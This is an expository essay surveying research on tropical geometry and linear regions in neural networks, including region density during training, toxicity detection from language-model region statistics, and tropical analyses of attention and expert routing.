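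u₁ ≤ 2, u₂ ≤ 1, u₃ ≤ 1 + min(u₁, u₂), u₄ ≤ 1/2 + max(u₁, u₂).

In the limit, every variable on the central path is as large as the constraints allow at each level of the objective. As u₁ falls from 2 to 1, u₄ falls from 2.5 to 1.5 while u₃ stays at 2. As u₁ falls from 1 to 0, u₃ falls from 2 to 1 while u₄ stays at 1.5. The path has a corner at u₁ = 1, which divides it into two stretches. Each further pair of variables doubles the number of stretches, so the last of r pairs has 2ʳ⁻¹. With 40 variables and 61 constraints, that is 524,288 stretches.

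A straight step can follow only a small part of such a path. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the number of steps is at least the number of tropical segments in the path, where a tropical segment is the limit of a straight line on the logarithmic scale. This number grows exponentially with r. They also disprove a conjecture that the total curvature of the central path grows at most linearly with the number of constraints.

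This proof has to allow for approximation, since an interior point method only stays near the central path, and t is large but finite. Taking logarithms to base t makes the errors manageable, because an error by a factor of 2 shifts the logarithm by only 0.05 when t is a million, and by less as t grows. Allamigeon and colleagues calculate how large t must be for the argument to work. The number of digits in the required t grows exponentially with r, so the result does not contradict the known bound.

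*No self-concordant barrier interior point method is strongly polynomial* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and Vandame, 2022) extended the result to all self-concordant barriers, the standard family of penalties for interior point methods. It gives a linear program with n variables and 2n constraints on which these methods need at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For most of these barriers, the central path is not part of a polynomial curve, so the earlier proof does not apply. But on the logarithmic scale, the path has the same piecewise linear limit for every barrier. Tropical geometry thus supplied both a proof and a new way of seeing the problem.

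The result gives weaker support for using tropical geometry on neural networks. The linear programs contain a parameter t that can grow without limit, and tropical geometry describes what happens in that limit. The essayist already considered it suitable for asymptotic questions of this kind. A trained ReLU network has no such parameter and is already piecewise linear. The theorem also concerns specially constructed worst cases, and interior point methods remain indispensable in practice.

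It does show that tropical methods can handle some approximation. The errors involved here are constant factors, which vanish on the logarithmic scale as t grows. The difference between A and B, however, is a small error at a fixed scale, and no limit removes it.

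## Region density as a measure of curvature

*On polytopes* suggests that averages over many regions reflect how sharply the network's function bends, even if the shape of a single region is mostly noise. A researcher could then count the regions near an input and ignore their shapes.

The region density at an input is the number of region boundaries that pass through a small neighbourhood of it. In the three-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1), a disc of radius 0.1 meets no boundaries when centred at (−2, −2), one at (0, ½), and two at (0, 1).

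### Why sharp bends need more boundaries

Suppose a piecewise linear function of one variable stays within ε of a smooth target g. Take one of its linear pieces, with width h, ends a and b, and midpoint m. Any affine function L satisfies L(a) − 2L(m) + L(b) = 0. For the target, the same combination is about g″h²/4, where g″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. Each value of L is within ε of the target's, so the two combinations differ by at most 4ε. Hence |g″|h²/4 ≤ 4ε, or

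h ≤ 4√(ε/|g″|).

The pieces must therefore be narrow where the second derivative is large. For the target x⁴, the second derivative is 12x², which is 100 times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0.1, so the bound requires ten times as many breakpoints per unit of length near 1 as near 0.1. For 4x², the second derivative is constant, so the bound requires the same density of breakpoints throughout the interval.

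This is only a minimum, because a network can have extra boundaries where the target is straight. The density also doesn't depend on how strongly the function bends at each boundary.

### Density during training

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked region density during training to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly but does well on new data only much later. They also describe "delayed robustness", in which a network that already classifies test images well becomes resistant to adversarial examples only after much further training.

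They estimated the density around an image as follows:

1. Choose 25 random perpendicular directions and take the two points at a small distance r from the image along each of them, which gives 50 points. In most experiments r was 0.005.
2. Run all 50 points through the network.
3. In each layer, count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others.

The boundary of each such unit passes between the points, so this method counts boundaries rather than regions. It is approximate in deeper layers because the earlier layers distort the neighbourhood. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimate followed the same trend as an exact count of regions.

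Humayun and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, and convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on photographs. In most cases, the region density around the data first fell, then rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. Robustness improved during this last fall. In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 digits, the last fall in density and the improvement in robustness both began after about 10,000 steps. The researchers also counted sign changes in the preactivations of two transformers with smooth activation functions, one trained on modular addition and one on Shakespeare's text, and saw a similar pattern.

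The density around random points also fell, so the region boundaries must have been concentrated somewhere else. Exact pictures of planes through three training images showed them concentrated around the decision boundary. In one digit network, two squares near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two squares of the same size further away contained 32,018 and 33,273. Huchette and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues had already observed in 2020 that region boundaries move away from the training data.

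### Magnets on a trampoline

The essayist explains the movement by analogy with small magnets glued to a loose trampoline. Some point up and some down, and neighbouring magnets tend to point the same way. When someone switches on a large magnet underneath, each small magnet first makes its own bump or dip. As the tension spreads through the fabric, the bumps and dips merge into flat plateaus, and the fabric curves sharply only at their edges. The essayist warns that the equations may differ and that two-dimensional pictures of high-dimensional spaces can mislead.

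A network with one input can show the same two stages. Suppose the training points 1, 2 and 3 have the label +1, and −1, −2 and −3 have the label −1. The network can fit them with six spikes, each 0.2 wide, and an output of 0 everywhere else. This takes 18 breakpoints, all within 0.1 of a training point. It can also fit them with a ramp that rises from −1 at x = −½ to 1 at x = ½ and is flat on either side. This takes two breakpoints, each 0.5 from the nearest training point. The ramp classifies 1.5 correctly and keeps its answer when the input 1 moves by 0.2, whereas the spikes give 0 in both cases.

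The analogy makes the results less surprising, and it doesn't involve regions. One would expect direct measurements of curvature to show the same movement from the data to the class boundaries.

### How general the pattern is

The word "always" in the title is too strong. Humayun and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales each unit's preactivation by its average and spread over a batch of inputs, prevented or greatly delayed the gain in robustness. They explain that it pulls the unit boundaries towards the training data. In a ResNet-18 trained with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, the density around test images kept rising and showed no sign of migration. This is a large exception because, they say, nearly all high-performing networks use batch normalization.

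*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also reports networks that did not show ordinary grokking within 400,000 steps. Four of five networks grokked in that time at depth 2, but none of five did at depth 4. Three of five did at depth 8, with residual connections and layer normalization added. These results limit the claim about grokking, but they don't test the explanation, because the study did not measure region density. The remaining networks might also have grokked with more training.

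Humayun and colleagues attribute grokking to the migration of the regions, but most of their evidence is that the two happen at the same time. Batch normalization affected both, but it also changes much else about training. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why the migration happens so late.

*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that different optimization settings produced regions with different sizes and differently oriented walls, even though the networks were about equally accurate. A difference in density between two networks may therefore be due more to how they were trained than to what they learned.

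### Density and slope

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, offer a partial theory. They define a smoothed density by adding random noise to every bias and averaging the amount of boundary in a tiny ball around the input. They then average over the data and show that the result is approximately

the sum over units i of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)),

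where zᵢ is the unit's preactivation without its bias, ∇zᵢ is its gradient and ρᵢ is the bell curve of the noisy threshold. The sum leaves out units that cannot affect the output at x.

In the one-input case of the formula, a unit switches where zᵢ(x) equals its threshold. When x moves a short distance dx, zᵢ moves by |zᵢ′|dx, and the chance that the threshold lies in that range is ρᵢ(zᵢ)·|zᵢ′|dx. A unit therefore contributes most to the region density when its preactivation is close to the threshold and changes quickly.

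Patel and Montúfar's main theorem on this question concerns total variation, which they define as the average length of the output's gradient over the data. By the chain rule, this length is at most the size of the gradient of a layer's preactivations times the steepness of the later layers. When the density is low, the preactivation gradients tend to be small, so the total variation also tends to be small unless the later layers are very steep. They also prove that the density is low when the layers map the surroundings of each data point into few dimensions.

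Low total variation can make a classifier more robust. Suppose a classifier has one input, its decision boundary is at a score of 0, and its score at a data point is above γ. For the label to change within a distance ε of that point, the score must fall by more than γ over that stretch. If the data have probability density at least c there, the total variation must be more than cγ. A total variation of cγ or less therefore rules out adversarial examples within ε of the point.

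However, the theorem relates density to slope, whereas the one-dimensional argument relates it to changes in slope. For example, the network ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x between 0 and 1, so its slope there is 1, although the nearest boundary is at −10. The theorem still holds, but its constants make the bound too loose to be useful in this case.

Patel and Montúfar also repeated the digit experiment and saw density and total variation fall together late in training while robustness rose. In other settings the relationship was more complicated, and they concluded that their bound may not fully explain it.

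### The linear mapping number

The essayist's preferred version of region density is the linear mapping number. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, designed it to work for smooth activation functions as well as for ReLU. They calculate it from a set of N inputs:

1. For each pair of inputs, take 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them and compute the network's outputs.
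2. Measure how close each output is to a straight-line function of the position, using r², the squared correlation. It is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a symmetric parabola. Average it over the outputs.
3. Put these averages into an N × N matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and find its eigenvalues.
4. Divide the absolute values of the eigenvalues by their sum to get numbers p₁, …, p_N that add up to 1.
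5. Compute the entropy S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The linear mapping number is 2ˢ.

An affine function has a linear mapping number of 1. If the inputs fall into c equal groups, with r² equal to 1 within groups and 0 between them, the linear mapping number is c. For ReLU(x) and the two inputs −1 and 1, r² is about 0.8. The normalized eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the linear mapping number is about 1.4, although the inputs lie in two regions. A slighter bend would give a number closer to 1, so this measure, unlike region density, depends on how much the function bends.

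Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on comparing two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit (XOR). After the networks fit the training data and before they generalized, the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output fell steadily. It was more linearly related to the test loss than the size of the weights was. For modular addition, measurements at the embedding layer and the second hidden layer showed little of this progress toward generalization.

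In the XOR task, the number rose again after generalization and then fell, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two solutions. It can treat the digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, which gives three cases for each of the five digits, or separately, which gives four. The totals, 5 × 3 = 15 and 5 × 4 = 20, match the turning points, but they did not look inside the network to check this explanation.

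### Detecting toxic text

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) use region statistics to detect toxic text. They compute seven numbers for each layer of a language model, based on how the layer's feedforward block divides the activation space. The essayist describes these as averages, minima, maxima and similar statistics of the units' signs. The researchers then train an ordinary classifier on the numbers from all layers, which total 224 for a model with 32 layers.

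The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent. This is the probability that a toxic text gets a higher score than a non-toxic one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Numbers per text | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, linear classifier | 224 | 99.18 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B, linear classifier | 224 | 98.45 | 0.066 |
| Llama-2-7B, random forest, first 3 layers | 21 | 94.68 | 0.005 |
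| Mistral-7B, random forest, first 3 layers | 21 | 93.73 | 0.006 |
| Best of six existing detectors | – | 82.08 | 0.008 |

The statistics clearly contain information about toxicity. The comparison with existing detectors is harder to interpret, because Balestriero and colleagues trained their own classifiers for this task, while the existing detectors appear to be ready-made models. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the language models' ordinary activations, which would show whether region statistics have any advantage over those activations.

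The essayist suggests that the statistics separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. Llama-2 was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The essayist thinks RLHF resembles memorizing exceptions, so the model's function should be sharply curved where RLHF determines its behaviour and smoother where pretraining does. Toxic inputs that RLHF failed to cover would then be distinguishable by their low curvature. The essayist calls this understanding of the experiment "likely flawed", and predicts that one measure of density alone would work fairly well.

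Balestriero and colleagues included Mistral-7B because it had not gone through RLHF, and it scored within one percentage point of Llama-2 in both tests. RLHF may contribute to the result for Llama-2, but it cannot be the main reason the method works. The classifier also combines many statistics, so its accuracy doesn't show that density is the one that matters.

### When density and bending come apart

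*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) compares region density with a more direct measure of nonlinearity. It counts the regions crossed by a straight line between two inputs, and also calculates the absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along that line and the straight line joining the output's values at the two ends. For s·ReLU(t − ½) with t between 0 and 1, the deviation is s/8, so it grows with the size of the bend, while the number of regions is always two.

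The experiment used 1,024 closed paths, each joining a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. The networks were VGG8 and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The rank correlation between density and deviation across the paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and training setting. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the paths in the same order.

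They also compared pairs of networks in which one should be more nonlinear, for example because it had to memorize wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, the table gives the percentage of paths on which each measure was higher for that network.

| More nonlinear network, against the other | Network type | Deviation | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels, against clean labels | VGG8 | 100 | 0 |
| 20% noisy labels, against clean labels | ResNet-18 | 100 | 95 |
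| No data augmentation, against augmentation | VGG8 | 98 | 66 |
| No data augmentation, against augmentation | ResNet-18 | 100 | 3 |
| Trained, against untrained | VGG8 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained, against untrained | ResNet-18 | 100 | 79 |

In VGG8, noisy labels made the function more nonlinear but reduced the density on nearly every path. When Gamba and colleagues trained wider versions of ResNet-18 on data with 20% noisy labels, the density kept rising, but the deviation peaked at the same width as the test error and then fell with it. The wider networks had more regions, but neighbouring regions computed more similar affine functions.

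These results show that density is a poor way to compare networks of different sizes or designs. They count less against the findings of Humayun and colleagues, who followed one network through training, so the number of units stayed the same. But the correlations across paths are also low within single networks, which is a problem for reading density as local curvature. The two sets of findings may still be compatible, because all these paths stay close to training images, whereas Humayun and colleagues found the large differences in density between the data and the decision boundary.

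A direct test would be cheap. The method of Humayun and colleagues already evaluates the network at x + rv and x − rv for each direction v. One more evaluation, at x itself, gives the second difference

f(x + rv) − 2f(x) + f(x − rv),

which is zero if no boundary lies between the points and otherwise reflects the size of the bends. One could then check whether density predicts robustness or test error better than the second difference does. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made this comparison, and the results of Gamba and colleagues favour the direct measure.

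Region density could still be useful for studying what happens inside a network. As Humayun and colleagues point out, it shows how many combinations of active units the network uses near an input. A measure of the output's curvature would miss changes in these combinations when their effects on the output cancel, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere even though both units switch at zero.

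### Probabilities over regions

*From Hard to Soft* (2018) replaces the single region of an input by a probability for each region. As the essayist explains it, the method starts from a convex piecewise linear function, which is the maximum of affine terms ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ, and replaces the maximum by a noisy softmax. Without the added noise, term i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / (exp(ℓ₁/T) + … + exp(ℓₖ/T)).

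The temperature T controls how widely the probability spreads across the terms. As T approaches 0, all of it goes to the largest term, which recovers the exact region.

For max(0, x, 2x − 1) with T = ½, the input x = 0.9 lies in the region where the middle term is largest, but close to the breakpoint at 1. The three terms have probabilities 0.08, 0.50 and 0.41. At x = 3, far from any breakpoint, the last term has probability 0.98.

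These probabilities are exactly related to the curvature of T·log(exp(ℓ₁/T) + … + exp(ℓₖ/T)), a smooth version of the maximum. With one input, the function's slope is the probability-weighted average of the terms' slopes, and its second derivative is the variance of those slopes, weighted the same way, divided by T. In the example, the second derivative is about 0.78 at x = 0.9 and 0.04 at x = 3. Uncertainty between regions therefore produces much more curvature when their slopes are very different than when they are nearly equal, a difference that a plain count of boundaries misses.

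The method applies only to convex functions, and a trained network is usually a difference f − g of two convex functions. One could soften f and g separately, but the probabilities would then depend on which pair is chosen to represent the network. The essayist sees the method as a first step towards a "statistical geometry" of networks, in which regions matter only as far as they capture the geometry of the underlying function.

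### Neural collapse

The essayist makes an exception for the piecewise linear structure seen in neural collapse. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations to all training inputs of a class. The network is then almost constant around the data of each class. Patel and Montúfar note that low total variation over the data is consistent with this.

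Such a plateau can contain many activation regions, as long as their affine maps are all nearly constant and nearly equal. The essayist suggests that methods for studying exact linear pieces might work better on these large, approximate ones, but admits that they don't understand neural collapse well.

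## Smooth activations and attention in language models

Exact linear regions exist only in piecewise linear networks, and current language models are not piecewise linear. *On polytopes* treats piecewise linearity as an incidental feature of early networks. It argues that people used ReLU because it was good enough to approximate any function, and that other activation functions are now more efficient for most problems. It adds that the choice often matters little, because one reasonable activation function can usually imitate another, at least in shallow networks. The essay draws a comparison with polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, although nobody concludes from this that experts on polynomials must be good at analysis.

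A commenter replied that piecewise linear functions are natural because they are simple and solve various optimization problems. For example, the curve through a set of data points with the smallest average squared slope connects neighboring points with straight segments. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the line y = x has an average squared slope of 1, while y = x² has 4/3. The length of the shortest route through a road network is also a piecewise linear function of the road lengths, since it is the minimum of finitely many sums.

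However, if we penalize the squared second derivative instead of the squared slope, the best curve is a cubic spline, which has no corners. The reply shows that piecewise linear functions have uses beyond ReLU networks, but not that language models compute them.

### What current models use

Language models are usually transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each have an attention layer and a feedforward network. The attention layer moves information between tokens, and the feedforward network processes each token separately. Older GPT-style models use GELU in the feedforward network and layer normalization before or after each layer. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) replaces GELU and layer normalization with SwiGLU and RMSNorm to build a Llama-style model. *SiameseNorm* (2026) uses the same pair in its OLMo-style models, and *M²RNN* (2026) uses it in all its language models. *Confidence-Adaptive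 SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes SwiGLU as part of the standard design for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small feedforward networks.

These are research models, so they are only indirect evidence about the models companies release. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's own account, confirms that two mixture-of-experts models use RMSNorm.

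None of these components has exact linear regions. GELU's second derivative is zero only at two points, ±√2, so no stretch of its graph is straight. SwiGLU uses a similar curve, SiLU, for which *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) gives the formula

SiLU(u) = u / (1 + exp(−u)).

SiLU is close to ReLU far from zero. For example, SiLU(5) is about 4.97, while ReLU(5) is 5. But a SwiGLU unit multiplies SiLU of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum, so replacing SiLU with ReLU would not make the unit piecewise linear. If both weighted sums equal x, the unit with ReLU would compute x² for positive x.

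RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Without the constants, it sends (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13) and (4, 3) to (1.13, 0.85). An affine map would send the midpoint (3.5, 3.5) to the average of these outputs, (0.99, 0.99), but RMSNorm sends it to (1, 1). The softmax in the attention layer is also curved, since for two scores each output is the logistic function of that score minus the other.

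### The zero-temperature limit

The usual bridge from smooth functions to tropical geometry is the formula

t·log(exp(a/t) + exp(b/t)),

a smooth version of max(a, b) with temperature t. If a is at least as large as b, we can take it out of the logarithm and get

a + t·log(1 + exp(−(a − b)/t)).

The second term is the error. It is never more than t·log 2, so it vanishes as t tends to 0.

| a and b | Exact maximum | t = 1 | t = 0.1 |
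|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.000005 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.693 | 1.069 |

When a and b are equal, the error is exactly t·log 2, so lowering the temperature t from 1 to 0.1 makes it ten times smaller. When a and b differ by 1, the same change makes the error about 69,000 times smaller.

The derivative of the smooth maximum with respect to a is a's softmax weight, the same kind of weight used in the previous section to assign inputs softly to regions.

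SiLU also has a temperature version, u / (1 + exp(−u/t)), which tends to ReLU as t approaches 0. This limit doesn't make a whole language model piecewise linear, because SwiGLU's product remains quadratic and RMSNorm has no temperature parameter.

### Attention with fixed keys

In an attention layer, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. For a token with query q, the score of key kⱼ is q·kⱼ. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

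Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, hold the keys fixed, vary the query and let the temperature go to zero, so that the highest-scoring key gets all the attention weight. They prove that the winning keys divide the space of queries into a power diagram, also called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, which Ma and Wolfinger also find in a model's output layer. Here the centres are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths, so a query q belongs to the cell of the key kⱼ that minimises ‖q − kⱼ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖². This equals ‖q‖² − 2q·kⱼ, which is smallest for the key with the highest score.

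Long keys therefore have an advantage. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers and the keys are 3, 1 and −1. The query 1 equals the second key, but the first key wins with a score of 3 against 1. The second key never wins alone, because 3 scores higher for every positive query and −1 for every negative one. The winning score maxⱼ q·kⱼ is a tropical polynomial with real exponents. Its Newton polytope is the convex hull of the keys, and only keys at its corners can win alone. If all keys are different but equally long, each is a corner and wins for some query. Normalizing the keys, as *SiameseNorm* does for its OLMo-style models, moves them towards this case, although learned constants can make their lengths differ again.

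Su and Liu point out that counting every tie between two scores would give too many cells, because many ties only mark a change in order among keys that don't have the highest score. For example, ten keys can be ranked in up to 3,628,800 ways, but there are at most ten possibilities for which key scores highest.

The tropical polynomial describes which key wins, not what the layer outputs. Inside a cell the output is the winner's value vector, and at a boundary it jumps to another value vector. A tropical rational function cannot jump. To get one, Su and Liu let the values grow as exp(ṽⱼ/t) while t falls, and take t times the logarithm of the output. For each entry of the output, the limit is then

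maxⱼ(q·kⱼ + ṽⱼ) − maxⱼ q·kⱼ.

They call this an auxiliary construction and acknowledge that it is not how a standard transformer scales its values.

### Several heads and many layers

An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Each head divides the layer's input space according to which key scores highest, and overlaying these divisions gives one cell for each combination of winning keys that occurs. Su and Liu encode the overlay by adding the heads' winning scores. The Newton polytope of this sum is the Minkowski sum of the heads' polytopes, and its corners correspond to the cells of the overlay.

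With N tokens and H heads, there are at most Nᴴ joint cells. If the activation space has dimension d and there are at least d heads, there are also at most a constant times (HN)ᵈ⁻¹ cells. For example, two heads with four keys each could have 16 combinations of winning keys, but in the plane each head has at most four boundaries, all rays from the origin, so the overlay has at most eight cells.

Su and Liu overlook this limit in one of their illustrations. They say that the Minkowski sum of three polytopes in three dimensions, each with six corners, has 216 corners. An inequality in their proof shows that it has at most 108, because the sum cannot have more corners than the three pairwise sums together, and each pairwise sum has at most 36.

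For L blocks, they prove that the largest possible number of affine pieces grows with the number of tokens as

N^(L · min(H, d − 1)),

where the constant factor depends on H, d, L and the width of the feedforward networks. The upper bound multiplies the counts for successive blocks, as in ReLU networks. For the lower bound, they choose weights that make many small boxes of inputs select different keys. The attention layer moves all these boxes to the same place, and the feedforward network then stretches the result by a factor of 8N so that the next block can divide it again.

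With 8 heads, 12 blocks and a large enough d, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the growth term by 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Like the region bounds for ReLU networks, this result applies to the best possible weights, not to trained ones.

### What the model leaves out

The region count applies to a transformer with exact winners, ReLU feedforward networks and no normalization. Su and Liu exclude layer normalization and RMSNorm because neither is piecewise linear. If the queries in a single attention layer have no bias, RMSNorm's division doesn't affect the layer's cells, because dividing the input by a positive number divides all the scores by that number and the same key wins. Over many layers, however, the division makes the function curved, so the count for a deep model depends on leaving RMSNorm out.

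Assuming fixed keys is a further restriction. Most language models let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if we vary only the last token, the earlier tokens' keys stay fixed in every layer. The assumption then fails only for the last token's own key, but this is enough to make the boundaries curved. Suppose the last token's query and key both equal its vector (x, y), and another token has the fixed key (2, 0). The last token gives itself the score x² + y² and the other token the score 2x. The scores are equal on a circle of radius 1 around (1, 0), and the other token scores higher inside it. Su and Liu note that the boundaries are generally quadratic when the keys vary with the input.

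### Attention at a normal temperature

Trained models run at temperatures above zero. Standard attention divides the scores by the square root of the query's dimension, which Su and Liu treat as the temperature. This temperature is about 11.3 for the 128-dimensional heads in *Does the Mixer Matter?* If there are only two keys and one key's score is 10 higher before the division, that key gets 71% of the weight.

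Su and Liu prove that the key with the largest weight is the same at every temperature, so the power diagram correctly identifies that key in a smooth model too. But the largest weight can be small. If one key's score, after division by the temperature, is 1 higher than the scores of 999 tied keys, its weight is only about 0.3%.

Their other guarantees need a margin δ between the winner's score and every other score. With N keys and temperature t, the distance between the layer's output and the winner's value vector is then at most

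D·(N − 1)·exp(−δ/t),

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value vector and any other. They also prove that the output hardly changes as the query moves within such an area.

For 1,000 keys and t = 1, the margin must be about 11.5 to keep the error below 1% of D. Below a margin of 6.9, the bound exceeds D and is uninformative, because a weighted average of the values is never further than D from the winner's value. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of keys.

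The approximation fails near a boundary. When two keys tie and the others score far lower, the output is midway between their values at every positive temperature t, while zero-temperature attention jumps from one value to the other. Lowering t makes the transition narrower and steeper, since the slope at the tie with respect to the difference in scores is ‖v₁ − v₂‖/(4t). By contrast, the smooth maximum's error at a tie shrinks to zero with t.

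How useful the tropical description is for a trained model therefore depends on how often the model's attention scores have large margins. Su and Liu don't measure this or use their cells to interpret a model.

### Routing between experts

The selection of experts in a mixture-of-experts layer is exact at any temperature. A small router scores each expert, and only the k highest-scoring experts process the token. Laguna XS.2, for example, uses 8 of 256 experts per token, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

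Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, describe this choice in tropical terms. With scores that are affine in the router's input and k = 1, the winning score is a tropical polynomial and the cells again form a power diagram. For larger k, the chosen set has the largest total score. With three experts and k = 2, this total is

max(z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃),

which is also the first half of the formula for the median of three numbers. Each pair of experts has a convex cell. The inputs that use a particular expert form a union of such cells, which need not be convex.

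If each of N experts is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of H units, and the input has d dimensions, they bound the number of regions by C(N, k) times the maximum for a single layer of kH units. The factor C(N, k) is the number of possible sets of k experts, which is about 4 × 10¹⁴ when 8 of 256 experts are selected. They also claim a matching lower bound, up to a constant factor, which requires weights for which every set of k experts is selected for some input. No such weights exist when the input has too few dimensions. For example, with a one-dimensional input, four experts and k = 2, at most four of the six pairs can be selected. Suitable weights always exist in 2k dimensions, and language models have far more.

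For k greater than 1, the layer is not exactly linear within each region, even with ReLU experts, because it weights the chosen experts' outputs by a softmax of their scores. The experts in current models are not piecewise linear either. The tropical description therefore carries over only to the boundaries between sets of experts. If the router has no bias, these boundaries also stay flat when RMSNorm comes before the router, for the same reason as in attention.

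A researcher could therefore record which experts a token uses and treat the cells as exact units of description. Su and colleagues don't attempt this. The four contributions they list are all theoretical and cover the geometry of routing, region bounds, low-dimensional data and the choice of expert sizes.

### Attention as path-finding

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) make the stronger claim that, in the same limit, the output of attention tends to maxⱼ(Aⱼ + vⱼ), where Aⱼ is the score a token gives token j and vⱼ is token j's value. Stacking L layers would then find the path of L steps with the largest total score, as the Bellman–Ford algorithm does for routes in a network. They suggest that this explains chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

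The theorem is false as stated. With scores 1 and 0 and values 0 and 5, all the weight goes to the first token, so the output tends to 0, but the formula gives 5. The proof correctly shows that the output tends to the value of the highest-scoring token. It then wrongly equates that value with the maximum over tokens of score plus value.

Exact attention follows the best single link at each step, which need not give the best path. In Alpay and Senturk's example, token 3 can be reached from token 0 directly, with a score of 5, or through token 1, with a score of 4 on each link. The path through token 1 is best, with a total of 8. But token 3's link to token 0 scores 5 and its link to token 1 scores only 4, so exact attention copies from token 0.

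A maximum of scores plus values does appear in Su and Liu's auxiliary construction, where the values grow as the temperature falls. Alpay and Senturk prove nothing about that case. They report no experiments and leave to future work whether real models search for paths.

### An architecture built on maxima

Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, don't take a limit of ordinary attention. They replace it with a layer that computes maxima and sums directly:

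1. Take the logarithm of the positive inputs and shift the results by learned amounts. Inputs that are zero or negative become −∞.
2. Compute queries, keys and values by max-plus matrix multiplication, which replaces sums of products with maxima of sums.
3. Score each key by minus its distance from the query, where the distance is the largest difference between their entries minus the smallest.
4. For each entry of the output, take the maximum over all keys of the score plus that entry of the value, then apply the exponential function.

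For the query (3, 1) and the key (1, 0), the differences are 2 and 1, so the distance is 1 and the score is −1. Between the logarithm and the exponential, every step is piecewise linear.

They prove that this layer can do what Alpay and Senturk claim for ordinary attention. For any network of N points with weighted links, there is a tropical transformer with T layers and N heads per layer that carries out T steps of the search for the best path. They prove that suitable transformer weights exist, but not that training finds them.

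They trained the tropical transformer on eleven algorithmic tasks and compared it with models of the same depth, width and number of heads that used ordinary softmax attention or an adaptive softmax. The test inputs were longer than those in training, contained larger numbers, or had been deliberately altered. The tropical version was best in 29 of the 33 comparisons. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which account for both missed answers and false alarms. A perfect score is 100%.

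| Task | Test | Softmax | Adaptive softmax | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the k-th smallest number | longer lists | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Find the k-th smallest number | larger numbers | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Find the outermost points of a set | longer lists | 45% | 49% | 95% |
| Decide if some numbers add up to a target | disturbed inputs | 2% | 3% | 85% |
| Decide if three numbers add up to a target | larger numbers | 28% | 30% | 25% |

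Some of the tropical model's other improvements were small. On the fractional knapsack problem with longer inputs, its mean squared error was 117, compared with 118 and 125 for the other models. The large improvements were on problems that people solve by taking maxima or comparing sums, which suits the layer's design.

Hashemi and colleagues plotted attention weights for two of the tasks, after training on lists of 8 numbers. On lists of up to 1,024 numbers, the tropical heads kept their weight concentrated, while the softmax heads spread theirs more thinly as the lists grew. The plots directly show what happens inside a trained network, but one built to use tropical operations. Hashemi and colleagues have not shown that the design works for language or images, and they warn that its operations could require a lot of computation at scale.
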